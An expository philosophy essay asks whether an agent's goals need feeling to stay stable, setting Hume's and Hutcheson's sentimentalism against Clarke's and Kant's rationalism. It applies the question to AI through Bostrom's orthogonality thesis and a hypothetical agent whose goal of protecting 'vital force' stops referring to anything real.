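# Do Stable Goals Require Feeling? Sentimentalism, Rationalism and the Goals of AI

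## What does it mean for a goal to be stable, and to need feeling?

Sentimentalism and rationalism are families of views in moral philosophy about where values and motives come from. Sentimentalists trace them to feeling or desire. Rationalists hold that reason can discover what an agent ought to do and move the agent to do it. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, takes the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) as the arch sentimentalist and the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) as the arch rationalist.

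The debate began over human beings, but it also matters for any agent that pursues a goal without feeling anything about it, as an artificial intelligence (AI) might. If feeling keeps goals stable, such an agent's goal may change when the agent learns something that overturns its beliefs about the world. If reason keeps them stable, the lack of feeling may not matter, though reasoning could also lead the agent to abandon its original goal. "Stable" and "feeling" each cover several things that can vary separately, and much of the dispute depends on which ones a philosopher means.

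### Beliefs, desires and final goals

A belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, but an agent whose desire doesn't match the world tries to change the world. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true if they match the world, and desires to imperative sentences, which are satisfied if the world changes to match them. Philosophers still disagree about what this comparison literally means. Some think a single state could have both directions of fit, and call such states "besires".

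People want many things only as a means to something else, as a traveller wants a bus ticket. A desire is intrinsic if the person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, even if he would also lose sleep if the child did badly. A final goal is likewise something an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The AI could change its counting method every week and keep the same final goal.

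Bostrom uses such cases to argue for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and a possible combination may not last. Bostrom acknowledges that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, for example, might not stay intelligent for long.

### Goals without feeling

A sentiment is an emotion, or a lasting disposition to feel emotions, towards some kind of object. *Sentimentalism* (Kauppinen 2012) describes the philosopher Jesse Prinz's version, on which a moral sentiment is a disposition to respond to certain actions with emotions such as guilt, anger or gratitude. Someone can therefore have a sentiment against stealing even while asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) uses the word more broadly, to include desires and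 plans. On that usage, "motivation requires sentiment" is close to a truism for anyone who thinks that motivation requires desire. It is a much stronger claim, and may well be false, if sentiments are emotions.

A conative state is any state that moves an agent towards an end, such as a desire or an intention, whether or not the agent feels it. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes "philosophical Vulcans", imaginary beings who would have conative states without emotions. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They would not eat good food for enjoyment, but they could still have the goal of advancing science, judge that goal important, and work towards it.

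Chalmers points out that people do many mundane things without any accompanying feeling, and that neuroscientists distinguish a brain system for "wanting" from one for "liking", each of which can operate without the other. This is decent evidence that a particular episode of motivation can occur without pleasure, but weaker evidence about a creature that never had the capacity for pleasure, since the brains in question have both systems. Some philosophers, including Galen Strawson and Declan Smithies, tie desire itself to pleasure or satisfaction, and on their theories Vulcans have no desires. A rationalist can also think that feeling is indispensable. Chalmers quotes Kant, himself a rationalist, as saying that rational beings without the faculty of pleasure and displeasure would cognize all objects "without being moved by them".

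The phrase "purely cognitive goal" has a weak and a strict sense. In the weak sense, an agent holds the goal without felt emotion. In the strict sense, the goal consists of beliefs alone, with no desire or other conative state. A Vulcan's goal of advancing science is purely cognitive in the weak sense. It is also purely cognitive in the strict sense if the Vulcan's judgment that science is important leads to action by itself. Chalmers prefers to say that the judgment grounds a non-affective desire, which would make the goal purely cognitive only in the weak sense.

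The Humean theory of motivation says that belief alone never motivates and that every motive includes a desire, which rules out strictly cognitive goals. Some of its opponents think that desiring something is the same as believing it is good. David Lewis objected that rational agents revise beliefs and desires by different rules, so equating desires with such beliefs leads to inconsistency within standard decision theory. Several philosophers have since tried to repair the view.

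The Humean theory could be true without posing a problem for a machine that has goals but no emotions. On the most widely held theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A machine that picks its actions this way has desires, and its goal is purely cognitive only in the weak sense. To raise a problem for such a machine, a sentimentalist has to show that desires need feeling, or that feeling does something for a goal besides moving the agent.

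### The agent that guards vital force

Suppose engineers tell an agent to protect everything that has vital force. Its world model, meaning the objects, properties and laws it uses to represent the world, includes a force that oaks, yeast and dogs have and stones lack. The agent then learns that there is no such force.

Serious scientists once believed in a vital force. Bechtel and Richardson (1998), in *Vitalism*, recount how the chemist Justus Liebig, studying metabolism in 1842, posited such a force, which he thought comparable to gravity, to regulate the reactions he had traced. The anatomist Xavier Bichat had earlier attributed special vital properties to living tissue because it maintains itself against physical and chemical processes that would otherwise destroy it. Jacob Berzelius denied in 1836 that living matter had any force of its own, though he allowed for one in the development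 of organic form. Vitalism is now discredited, but many vitalists were accomplished experimenters, and engineers who relied on good physiology in 1842 could have given the agent this instruction in good faith.

De Blanc (2011) observed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a goal designers state in the terms of one world model may not be well defined in the next. The agent could drop the goal. It could also apply it to whatever has a metabolism, which Liebig's force was supposed to regulate, or to any self-maintaining system, since self-maintenance was Bichat's evidence for vital properties. Or it could apply the goal to sentient beings, on the thought that living things deserved protection because some of them can feel.

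These successors differ in what they cover. Yeast has a metabolism and presumably no feelings. A machine that repairs itself might count as self-maintaining without having a metabolism in the biological sense, and a conscious computer, if there could be one, might qualify through sentience alone. A dog qualifies by every criterion, so an agent running a kennel might never need to find out which goal it now had.

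Biology will not settle whether the agent is alive. Gayon (2010) describes a standard family of definitions of life that require both self-maintenance in the individual and open-ended evolution in a collection of similar entities. A lone self-repairing machine would meet the first requirement but not the second. Gayon also describes another family of definitions that leave out reproduction and evolution and take "a sort of psychic view of the living". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on life points out that anyone may define living things as carbon-based reproducing entities, but that doing so excludes silicon-based life by fiat and persuades nobody who doubted the definition.

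*Rescuing the utility function*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a similar case. Someone values warmth, comes to believe that warmth is a fluid called caloric, and decides that the fluid is what matters. Scientists then discover that there is no caloric, only particles in disordered motion. This person could give up on warmth, look for the nearest thing to caloric (electricity, maybe), or return to the liking for warmth they had before the theory and attach it to the moving particles. Each outcome is consistent, in that an agent who had fully settled into it would not want to move to another, so the person cannot choose between them on the basis of consistency alone.

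Arbital favours going back to the earlier feeling when the theory rested on a factual mistake. This assumes there is an earlier feeling, and the guardian may have none, because its goal was given to it in terms of vital force. Sentimentalists and rationalists would probably disagree about whether something other than feeling could take its place.

### Force, content and endorsement

A goal keeps its force as long as it still moves the agent. Philosophers usually measure the strength of a desire by its power over action. If an agent believes it can satisfy either of two desires but not both, the stronger is the one it is disposed to act on, other things being equal. This measure is imperfect, because a parent who is sleepy or in low spirits may be slower to help a child but want the child's welfare just as much.

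A goal keeps its content as long as its terms still pick out the same things. One way to find the content is to ask what would satisfy the goal. If Nora wants tea, the content of her goal depends on whether she wants to drink it or just own a cup of it, and whether getting it next year would be soon enough.

An agent continues to endorse a goal as long as it still thinks the goal is worth pursuing. Endorsement often shows in what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, someone woken by a drunken reveller may want to yell out of the window and also want not to act on that desire.

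Any of these can fail while the others hold. A former smoker's craving can keep its force and content years after the smoker stopped endorsing it. A doctor in a deep depression may still think patients' health is worth pursuing but be unable to get out of bed. If the guardian switched to protecting whatever has a metabolism, it could do so as vigorously as before and with full approval, and only the content of its goal would have changed.

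The guardian could also keep the content of its goal unchanged. It would still be committed to protecting everything that has vital force, and since nothing does, it would have nothing to do. So an agent's designers would not always want the content of its goals to be stable. The claim that goals need feeling to be stable could mean that feeling supplies a goal's force, that it fixes what the goal is about, or that the agent's endorsement of the goal rests on it. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

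### Drift, refinement and revision

Some changes to a goal's content are improvements from the agent's own point of view. When Nora is handed stale tea, or tea with arsenic in it, she may protest that this was not what she wanted. If she then states her desire more exactly, she refines it, and the original desire supports the change. A justified revision goes further and replaces some of the content because a standard the agent accepts requires it. For example, someone who cares about consistency and discovers that two of their final goals conflict may give one up for that reason.

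Drift is a change in a goal's content that has no support from the original goal or from any standard the agent accepted before the change. If standards adopted along with the change also counted, no change that came with its own justification would be drift.

Bostrom uses "drift" more loosely when he remarks that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. He does distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. His example of the first is a person who does not much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. On the stricter definition this need not be drift, since the person may already want to become someone who cares in that way. If the new value grew without support from anything in the person's earlier outlook, it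 would be drift. Few parents would regret such a change, so drift is not necessarily bad.

Whether the guardian's change is a justified revision or drift depends on why it changes. Suppose it already accepted a rule that when a term in its instructions fails, it should work out what the engineers were trying to protect. Changing its goal to protecting sentience is a justified revision if that inquiry leads it there, but drift if it picks sentience because the word happened to lie close to "vital force" in its memory. An observer who watched only which creatures it protected could not tell which had happened.

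### What sentimentalists and rationalists claim

Kauppinen's entry on sentimentalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A handyman, J., spends a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows and asks for nothing. A few days later the neighbour suggests they take a scuba diving course together. J. says he would love to but cannot afford it, and the neighbour goes alone. Most people feel some irritation with the neighbour and think he acted wrongly. Sentimentalists believe that the feeling and the thought are closely related and that the feeling comes first in some important way. Kauppinen separates four theses about how. Explanatory sentimentalists hold that such emotions fundamentally explain why people judge the neighbour to have done wrong. Judgment sentimentalists hold that the judgment is itself at least partly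 an emotion or similar attitude, or is a belief about emotions. Metaphysical sentimentalists hold that the act is wrong because of the emotions it causes or merits, or that its wrongness is merely a projection of them. Epistemic sentimentalists hold that emotions are a basic source of moral knowledge or justification.

These theses are logically independent. For instance, a philosopher could hold that an act is wrong if it merits anger, and also that a perfectly calm person can correctly believe that an act merits anger.

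The explanatory and judgment theses bear most directly on motivation. Kauppinen sets out an argument for each, and both start from motivational internalism, the thesis that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Hume's argument for the explanatory thesis adds that reason alone does not motivate, and concludes that moral judgments do not come from reasoning. The argument for the judgment thesis adds that only states with a desire's direction of fit can motivate by themselves, and concludes that moral judgments consist at least partly of such states. This conclusion requires a conative state but leaves open whether it has to be felt, so a Vulcan could satisfy it. The metaphysical and epistemic theses concern what makes something valuable and how an agent could know that it is. They matter more to a goal's content and endorsement than to its force.

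Rationalism also divides into several theses. *The many moral rationalisms* (2018), a collection that Jones and Schroeter edited, distinguishes four: that reason is the source of moral judgment, that moral requirements consist in what practical reason delivers, that people can know these requirements a priori (without relying on experience), and that the requirements entail valid reasons for action. None of these theses includes the claim that reason can move anyone to act. A person might work out by reason alone what morality requires, have a valid reason to do it, and still not do it. To explain how reason motivates, a rationalist needs a further premise. Motivational internalism, the view that moral judgment brings motivation with it, would be enough, because reasoning that produced the judgment could then move people. Hume accepted that moral judgments move people, and for that reason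 denied that reasoning alone could produce them.

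## What did Hume say reason can do to a passion?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume denied that reasoning alone can move anyone to act, but he thought a passion often ends when someone corrects the false belief it is based on. Scholars cite the *Treatise* by book, part, section and paragraph, so 2.3.3.4 is the fourth paragraph of Book 2, Part 3, Section 3. "Passion" was Hume's word for desires and emotions of every intensity, from rage to a settled wish for a long life.

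### Clarke and Hutcheson

Hume's main target was the Anglican clergyman Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), who held that morality consists of "necessary and eternal" relations between things, which even God could not change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Clarke thought that denying the wrongness of killing an innocent person was as irrational as denying that three times three is nine. On this view, some values, like arithmetic, cannot be overturned by any discovery in physics or biology.

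Fieser (2001), in *Moral Reason versus Moral Feeling*, attributes to Clarke the claims that reason discovers moral truths and that it motivates people to follow them. As evidence for the second claim, Fieser cites Clarke's remark that people who are conscious of right and wrong are to that extent "under an obligation to act accordingly", but having an obligation to act is different from being motivated to act. Clarke knew that people often fail to do what they know to be right, which he blamed on the limits of human reason, distracting emotions and bad upbringing. Clarke thought that God has none of these handicaps and so always acts on the eternal rules.

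Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746) had attacked this kind of view before Hume. Kauppinen describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments* how Hutcheson distinguished "exciting reasons", which move people to act, from "justifying reasons", which explain why people approve of something. Philosophers now use "justifying reason" for a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, whereas Hutcheson was asking what in fact makes people approve.

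Hutcheson argued that reason can find the means to an end, but supplies neither our ultimate ends nor our approval. Ultimate ends come from selfish or benevolent passions, and approval comes from a "moral sense" that responds to benevolence. Someone without benevolence might know that a hundred happy people make a greater sum of happiness than one. Hutcheson thought this knowledge would not move them to help the hundred, just as knowing that a hundred stones outnumber one would not move a man "who has no desire of Heaps" to pile them up.

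The comparison works well against anyone who thinks that arithmetic motivates. But Clarke could reply that people are moved by the truth that they ought to help the hundred, which is not a truth about quantity. John Balguy, another rationalist, thought that a person with no natural compassion might still help someone in distress "merely from the reason of the thing" (quoted by Pigden in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*). So Hume needed an argument that covered every kind of truth.

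### Why reasoning needs a passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, section 2.3.3 of the *Treatise*, Hume sets out to prove that reason alone never motivates and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He first divides reasoning into two kinds. One concerns relations of ideas, as in mathematics. The other concerns matters of fact, especially causes and effects, which people learn from experience.

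Mathematical reasoning affects action only by helping people reason about causes. Hume's merchant adds up an account only to find out what sum will pay off a debt. Reasoning about causes affects action more directly. When people expect pleasure or pain from something, they feel desire or aversion towards it, and the feeling spreads to whatever they think would bring it about. They act differently if they change their minds about the causes, but Hume says "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it" (2.3.3.3). Someone who cared about neither a cause nor its effect would not be moved by learning that one produces the other.

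Pigden takes "alone" to mean without the help of a passion the person already has. For example, the belief that I will be poor in old age unless I save moves me only if I now care about my future self. Pigden also thinks Hume must be describing a causal limit on human minds, because Hume held that it is conceivable for anything to cause anything. If so, extending the claim to other kinds of mind requires further argument.

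Hume might use "reason" to mean the capacity to form any belief, or only the capacity to infer new ones. Kauppinen points out that Hume explicitly allows beliefs about pleasure to motivate, which favours the narrower reading. On that reading, Hume's thesis is weaker than the modern Humean theory of motivation, which covers every belief.

The most doubtful step is Hume's division of reasoning into two kinds. Kantians think there is also practical reasoning about what to do, and that it can motivate, so they think the division begs the question. Kauppinen replies that they must then explain why this further process counts as reasoning. The division seems fair enough against Clarke, who modelled moral knowledge on mathematics.

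Hume's other thesis is that reason cannot oppose a passion, because only an opposite impulse can hold back a passion and reason has no impulse of its own. He concludes that what people call a fight between reason and passion must be something else, and writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" (2.3.3.4).

### Passions as "original existences"

At 2.3.3.5 Hume adds that a passion is "an original existence" and copies nothing. His anger, he claims, no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, sick, or "more than five foot high" does. A belief is a kind of copy, and it is false if it doesn't match what it copies. A passion therefore can't be false, and reason, which is concerned with truth and falsehood, can't contradict it.

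The comparison with height is a poor one, because people are usually angry at someone about something, while height isn't directed at anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Hume by treating anger at a friend's betrayal as a response to the betrayal and not a representation of it. That may be true of anger, but it is harder to believe about desires such as Nora's desire for tea, which clearly has a content.

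Hume could concede this and keep most of his conclusion. Because of its direction of fit, a desire still can't be false in the way a belief can. But a desire with content can fail in another way, because the terms in which the agent thinks of its object may not refer to anything. This happens to the agent that guards vital force, since vital force doesn't exist. Hume's comparison of a passion to a person's height leaves out this possibility.

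Hume concludes that preferring "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason, so long as the preference rests on no false belief (2.3.3.6). He could still find the preference appalling, but he would be condemning it from sentiment. Bostrom discusses Hume's view in connection with the orthogonality thesis.

### What happens when a passion rests on a mistake

In the same paragraph, Hume allows that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief that something exists, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. He thinks that even then, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable, but the passion ends when the judgment is corrected. He may long for a fruit that he expects to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Likewise, a person who wants to do something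 only as a means becomes indifferent to it on learning that it won't work.

Hume returns to the fruit example at 3.1.1.12, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. This time a man mistakes a disagreeable fruit for a delicious one and also chooses the wrong way to reach it. Hume counts two errors and denies that there could be a third. If the man were right about both the taste and how to get the fruit, wanting it could not itself be a mistake.

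So reason has power over passions, and Pigden builds this into his reconstruction of the argument. In his version, only two things can conflict with a desire: another desire, or a belief that contradicts one on which the desire causally depends. How much learning can change a passion therefore depends on which beliefs, if any, the passion depends on. The longing for this particular fruit depends on a belief about its taste, but the liking for sweet things behind it may not depend on any belief. If so, that liking will survive disappointment with this fruit and lead the person to want another.

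Hume makes the process sound too smooth. He writes that passions yield "without any opposition" the moment people see the error (2.3.3.7), but plenty of people who are afraid of flying know that it is safe. Hume himself describes a similar case in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* (3.3.1.23). A building that looks likely to topple displeases us through "a kind of fear", even if we are certain that it is sound. He rightly adds that this is not the same fear we would have beneath a wall we thought unsafe, but evidently some feeling can outlast the belief that would justify it.

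The guardian of vital force belongs to Hume's first case, since its concern depends on something that does not exist. Suppose it cared about vital force only because it cared about suffering and thought that whatever had the force could suffer. Once it learned that there was no such force, its concern for the force would end, but it would still care about suffering and could use reasoning to work out which creatures can suffer. Now suppose it cared about vital force for its own sake. That concern would also end, but nothing in Hume's account would provide another to replace it. The guardian could establish by reasoning that yeast has a metabolism, but not that yeast is worth protecting. It might happen to acquire a new passion, but reasoning alone would not determine which one.

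Hume might not have thought the guardian had passions at all. At 3.3.1.2 he calls pleasure or pain the "chief spring or actuating principle of the human mind", and holds that without them people would be largely incapable of desire. Since this claim is about human minds and isn't absolute, it doesn't entirely rule out passions in a guardian that feels neither pleasure nor pain.

### Calm passions

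Hume holds that reason can't oppose a passion, and that people who feel it do so are mistaking another passion for reason (2.3.3.8). They confuse the two because reasoning and what he calls the calm passions both usually occur without noticeable emotion. The calm passions include instincts such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children, as well as a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Hume says they are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". In Pigden's example, a reformed smoker turns down a cigarette and credits her reason, but she is actually moved by a calm desire to live a long time, together with the belief that smoking kills.

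A calm passion can be strong. Hume observes in *Of the causes of the violent passions* (2.3.4.1) that a passion which has become "a settled principle of action" usually stops causing agitation, because habit and its own force have already made everything else give way. The intensity of a feeling is therefore a bad guide to its power over conduct. What people call strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones, and Hume thinks nobody manages it all the time.

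Interpreters disagree about whether people feel calm passions. *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* defends the view that they do, and that calm passions differ from violent ones in not disrupting a person's normal ways of thinking. One reason for this reading is that Hume thought we could not be mistaken about our own impressions, which is hard to reconcile with a feeling that goes wholly unnoticed. The reading also fits the *Treatise*, where he writes that calm passions produce "little emotion", not none. It fits the later *Dissertation on the Passions* less well, because Hume describes a calm passion there as moving the will "without exciting any sensible emotion", though by "emotion" he may just mean agitation. Either way, he shows that strong motivation needs little felt intensity, but not that it needs no feeling, a question later Humeans had to take up separately.

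Calm passions can also lose their influence when circumstances change. The same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is far away. Hume says at 2.3.7.3 that a broken mirror at home troubles us more than a house on fire hundreds of leagues away. He also retells a story about the Athenians, whose general Themistocles secretly planned to burn the fleets of the other Greek states so that Athens would command the sea. The Athenians had Aristides, whom they trusted, hear the plan for them. He reported that nothing could be more advantageous than the plan or more unjust, and they unanimously rejected it.

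A historian whom Hume had read thought this an extraordinary triumph of justice over interest, but Hume was less impressed. The Athenians knew of the advantage only in general terms, so it hardly stirred their imaginations, and their regard for justice had only a weak desire to overcome. Hume suspected that they would have found it much harder to refuse if they had heard the details.

### Do moral judgments come from reason?

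In Book 3 Hume uses the claim about motivation against Clarke. He argues that morals "excite passions, and produce or prevent actions" (3.1.1.6) and that reason alone does neither, so morals cannot come from reason alone. His evidence that morals move people is ordinary experience. People do their duty, and the thought that an action is unjust sometimes stops them. His argument doesn't require that thought to stop them every time.

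The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. Kauppinen points out that reasoning is a process and a moral judgment is a state. A process that does not motivate might still produce a state that does. Hume rules this out at 3.1.1.7 with the principle that "An active principle can never be founded on an inactive", but he doesn't defend it. The principle is also hard to reconcile with his own view that we can discover what causes what only by experience. The philosopher Rachel Cohon takes the argument to show only that telling right from wrong is a process driven by sentiment and distinct from reasoning. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves more room for reasoning to contribute.

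Hume also argues that reason has no moral facts to discover. Demonstration could find them only if morality consisted in relations, as Clarke thought. Hume gives the example of an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops and kills it (3.1.1.24). He asks which relation is missing here but present when a child murders a parent. The obvious answer is that the sapling has no will, but Hume replies that the will is only the cause of the child's act, so the relations are the same in both cases.

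Fieser thinks Clarke wins this exchange, because Clarke could say the relevant relation is *intentionally* killing an innocent person. Trees never do that. Fieser seems right. The sapling is a good counterexample to the view that destroying one's parent is wrong as such, but Clarke didn't need to hold that view.

Hume then looks for the wrongness of a murder among the facts of the case and finds only "passions, motives, volitions and thoughts". The vice doesn't appear, he writes at 3.1.1.26, until you look into "your own breast" and find a sentiment of disapproval. A rationalist can object that Hume misses the vice only because he has already decided what sort of fact to look for. His more lasting point against Clarke may be at 3.1.1.22: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." To prove that moral truths govern every rational mind, Clarke would have to show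 that knowing them must move every such mind, however different from ours. Hume answers that we can learn what influences what only from experience, and should not go beyond it. By the same standard, he could not claim to know that reason is inert in every possible mind.

### Sympathy and the common point of view

If moral judgments come from sentiment, we might expect them to vary as sentiments do. For Hume, the most important source of moral sentiment is sympathy, by which he means the way feelings pass from one person to another, as motion passes from one string to others wound equally tight. He writes at 3.3.1.7 that if he were present at a serious operation, seeing the irons heating and the bandages laid out would fill him with pity and terror even before it began.

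People sympathize more with friends than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners. Yet they give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England". Hume raises this as an objection to his own theory at 3.3.1.14, since approval that stays the same while sympathy varies might seem not to come from sympathy.

Hume replies that people correct for their position. Everyone's situation keeps changing, and people couldn't talk sensibly about character if each spoke only from their own position. So "we fix on some steady and general points of view" and judge from there. A face looks less attractive at twenty paces, but we don't call it less beautiful, because we know how it would look close up. A diligent servant may stir more affection in us than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but we don't conclude that the servant is the better man. We know Brutus would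 move us more if we were as close to him.

At 3.3.1.30 Hume says that people who take this "common point of view" set aside their own interests and consider how a person's character affects that person and those who deal with them. Those effects are the same whoever is judging, so people with different interests have something they can agree on.

Much of the steadiness in Hume's moral psychology comes from this correction, while the raw feeling keeps fluctuating. At 3.3.1.16 he admits that we sometimes correct only our language, "where the sentiments are more stubborn and inalterable", and a few paragraphs later that passions don't always follow our corrections. Feeling also contributes some stability. Hume believes that nothing short of disease or madness could remove the moral sentiments from human nature altogether, and calm passions can govern a person for years. But the judgment that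 a distant hero and a good neighbour deserve equal esteem remains stable because people reflect on what they *would* feel, and because they have to talk to each other.

That reflection looks much like reasoning. Whether Brutus would inspire more affection up close is a matter of fact, and someone could get the answer right while feeling very little. Cohon takes Hume to hold that moral judgments are true or false for roughly this reason, since they describe what gives human observers pleasure or pain. On that reading, sentiment determines what a moral judgment is about, and reasoning can help someone reach the judgment.

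This is a problem for the claim that moral judgments move people when reason cannot. At 3.3.1.23 Hume describes a house whose bad design displeases him on the owner's behalf, though he would not "give a shilling towards the rebuilding of it". He explains that sentiments can shape our taste while remaining in the imagination, but they "must touch the heart" to control our passions. A person might therefore disapprove of cruelty from the common point of view and do nothing about it, unless they also had some concern for its victims.

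Hume explains where the extra motivation comes from. Virtue produces love and vice produces hatred, and people naturally desire the happiness of those they love (3.3.1.31). He also thinks that the interests we see from the common point of view can outweigh our own in practice because they are more constant, even though they affect us more faintly. But if moral judgment needs help from love or benevolence before anyone acts on it, a rationalist can appeal to similar help. Pigden notes that some of Hume's passions, such as kindness to children, are dispositions to acquire desires, and thinks that the argument from motivation looks shaky once we take them into account. If people are generally disposed to want to do whatever they judge to be right, a moral judgment they reached by reason alone could also move them, and ordinary experience would look just as Hume describes it.

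## How did Kant and other rationalists explain motivation without prior feeling?

Hume thought that reasoning moves people only by directing a passion they already have. Kant agreed that people feel something when they act from duty, but he held that reason itself could produce this feeling, so they need no earlier passion. He had once been closer to the sentimentalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* quotes him describing moral principles in 1764 as the consciousness of "a feeling that lives in every human breast". Ware (2014), in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, finds Kant more hesitant than committed in these early writings. By 1770, Kant had decided that people know moral concepts through the understanding, not feeling. He then had to explain how such knowledge could move anyone.

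### Why feeling could not support a moral law

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts from what he takes to be the ordinary idea of duty. He says at 4:389 (volume 4, page 389 of the standard German edition) that if people ought not to lie, then no rational being ought to, human or otherwise. Such a law must hold with "absolute necessity", whatever an agent happens to want. Inclinations, Kant's word for habitual desires that rest on feeling, differ between people and change over time, and humans might have had quite different ones. Kant concludes that they can't be the basis of a moral law, which has to come from reason alone.

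The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections Kant later raised to theories that base duty on feeling. He argued that if such a theory were true, duty would bind tender-hearted people more than hard-hearted ones. Even if everyone had the same moral feelings, he thought, their agreement would be an accident. He told his students that God could have made us feel the same calm approval of vice that we supposedly feel of virtue.

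Motives raise a similar problem. Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same price (4:397). He does this because it is good for business, and the same motive would lead him to overcharge children if that became good for business. Kant calls right conduct from such a motive "only contingent and precarious" (4:390).

A law that doesn't depend on what people want can't require them to pursue goals such as wealth or happiness. Kant thinks it can require only that they act on principles fit to be laws for everyone. His test is therefore whether you could will that your maxim, the principle you are acting on, become a universal law. Someone in trouble who considers making a promise they don't intend to keep has a maxim that fails this test. If everyone in trouble made such promises, nobody would believe them, and they would no longer get anyone out of trouble (4:403).

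Kant claims that people can apply this test without knowing much about the world, but he also says that moral laws "require a power of judgment sharpened through experience" (4:389). For Kant, the law itself doesn't depend on experience, but people need experience to judge what it requires in a particular situation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone needs some sensitivity to other people and a grasp of local custom to tell whether an offer of help would be kind or condescending.

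The argument shows at most that *if* a moral law binds every rational being, it does not rest on feeling. Hume could accept that and still deny that any such law exists. He thought morality depended on human nature, so he would not have expected it to bind creatures with a different nature. Kant came to describe our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason". Walschots (2024) explains in *Kant and Hutcheson on the Psychology of Moral Motivation* that Kant thought this fact forces itself on us. A Humean will suspect that this awareness is a strong and widespread sentiment.

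### The philanthropist who stops feeling sympathy

At 4:398 Kant describes people so sympathetic that they enjoy spreading happiness, with no motive of vanity or advantage. He thinks they deserve praise and encouragement, but that their actions have no true moral worth, because they act from an inclination that only happens to agree with duty. He then imagines that one of them is overcome by grief and no longer moved by other people's distress, though he still has the means to help. The man tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps because it is his duty, and Kant says his action then has moral worth for the first time.

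Many readers have found this a cold view of kindness, and Hume would have disagreed with it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people who can do good only from a sense of duty lack some natural feeling, such as generosity or gratitude, and may well reproach themselves for it. But a reader can reject what Kant says about moral worth and still accept his description of what happens to the man. In this classic example of a principle outlasting a feeling, the man loses his sympathy but remains just as committed to the same goal of helping people in need.

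A Humean can reply that the man has lost only his *felt* sympathy, and that a calm passion, such as a desire to do his duty, now moves him. Kant says that the man acts "without any inclination", but he stipulates this, and a Humean can doubt that anyone acts this way. Kant's next case is harder for a Humean to explain. An honest man who is cold by temperament and had little sympathy to begin with also helps from duty. A lingering habit of sympathy won't explain much of this man's behaviour, though a desire to be decent might.

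Kant admits that even after the most searching self-examination, people can't rule out that a hidden impulse of self-love moved them when they believed they were acting from duty (4:407). He doesn't think this threatens morality, because reason commands what *ought* to happen. People ought to be honest with their friends even if there has never been an honest friend. This is a fair defence of duty, but it doesn't support the claim that reason can move people to do their duty.

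At 4:411, Kant says that the pure thought of duty influences the human heart more powerfully than any other incentive, and that teachers weaken this influence when they add further motives for being good. His one piece of psychological evidence is how people respond to a story about someone who did right under great temptation and wanted nothing in return. He says such stories make even fairly young children wish they could act like that. Even if he is right, children who wish to act that way may not do so, and the wish itself looks like a desire.

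### A feeling that reason produces

Kant defines duty as the necessity of acting "from respect for the law" (4:400). Respect sounds like a feeling, and in a note at 4:401 he anticipates the charge that he is hiding behind an obscure one. He replies that respect differs in kind from feelings such as fear, which objects cause by affecting our senses. Respect is produced by a concept of reason, when a person recognises that a law binds them. It is therefore an effect of the law on the person and cannot be the source of the law's authority.

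In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant tries to show how the moral law can motivate without prior feeling. He insists that the law must determine the will directly (5:71). An action that conforms to the law only because of a prior feeling has "legality, but not morality". According to Kant, everyone has self-love, a natural fondness for themselves, which the moral law restricts to what duty allows. Everyone is also prone to self-conceit, which he describes as treating the demands of self-love as though they were a law, and the moral law "strikes down" this tendency altogether.

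Kant thinks we can know without psychological research that a person will feel something when the moral law thwarts their inclinations, because inclinations rest on feeling. The person feels painful humiliation. But because the law comes from their own reason, they also feel respect for it, and even a kind of elevation. Kant compares the result to removing a counterweight from a scale, since the law weighs relatively more in the person's judgment once self-conceit loses its influence.

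Kant's best illustration of respect is about rank. The French writer Fontenelle had said that he bowed to a great man but his mind did not bow. Kant adds that when he meets a humble, ordinary man who is more upright than he is, his mind bows whether he likes it or not, however high he holds his head. Ware points to another passage (5:161), in which Kant imagines that only he knows he has wronged somebody. Vanity, selfishness and perhaps dislike of the other person all count against confessing. Discovering that he can set them aside gives him a new respect for himself.

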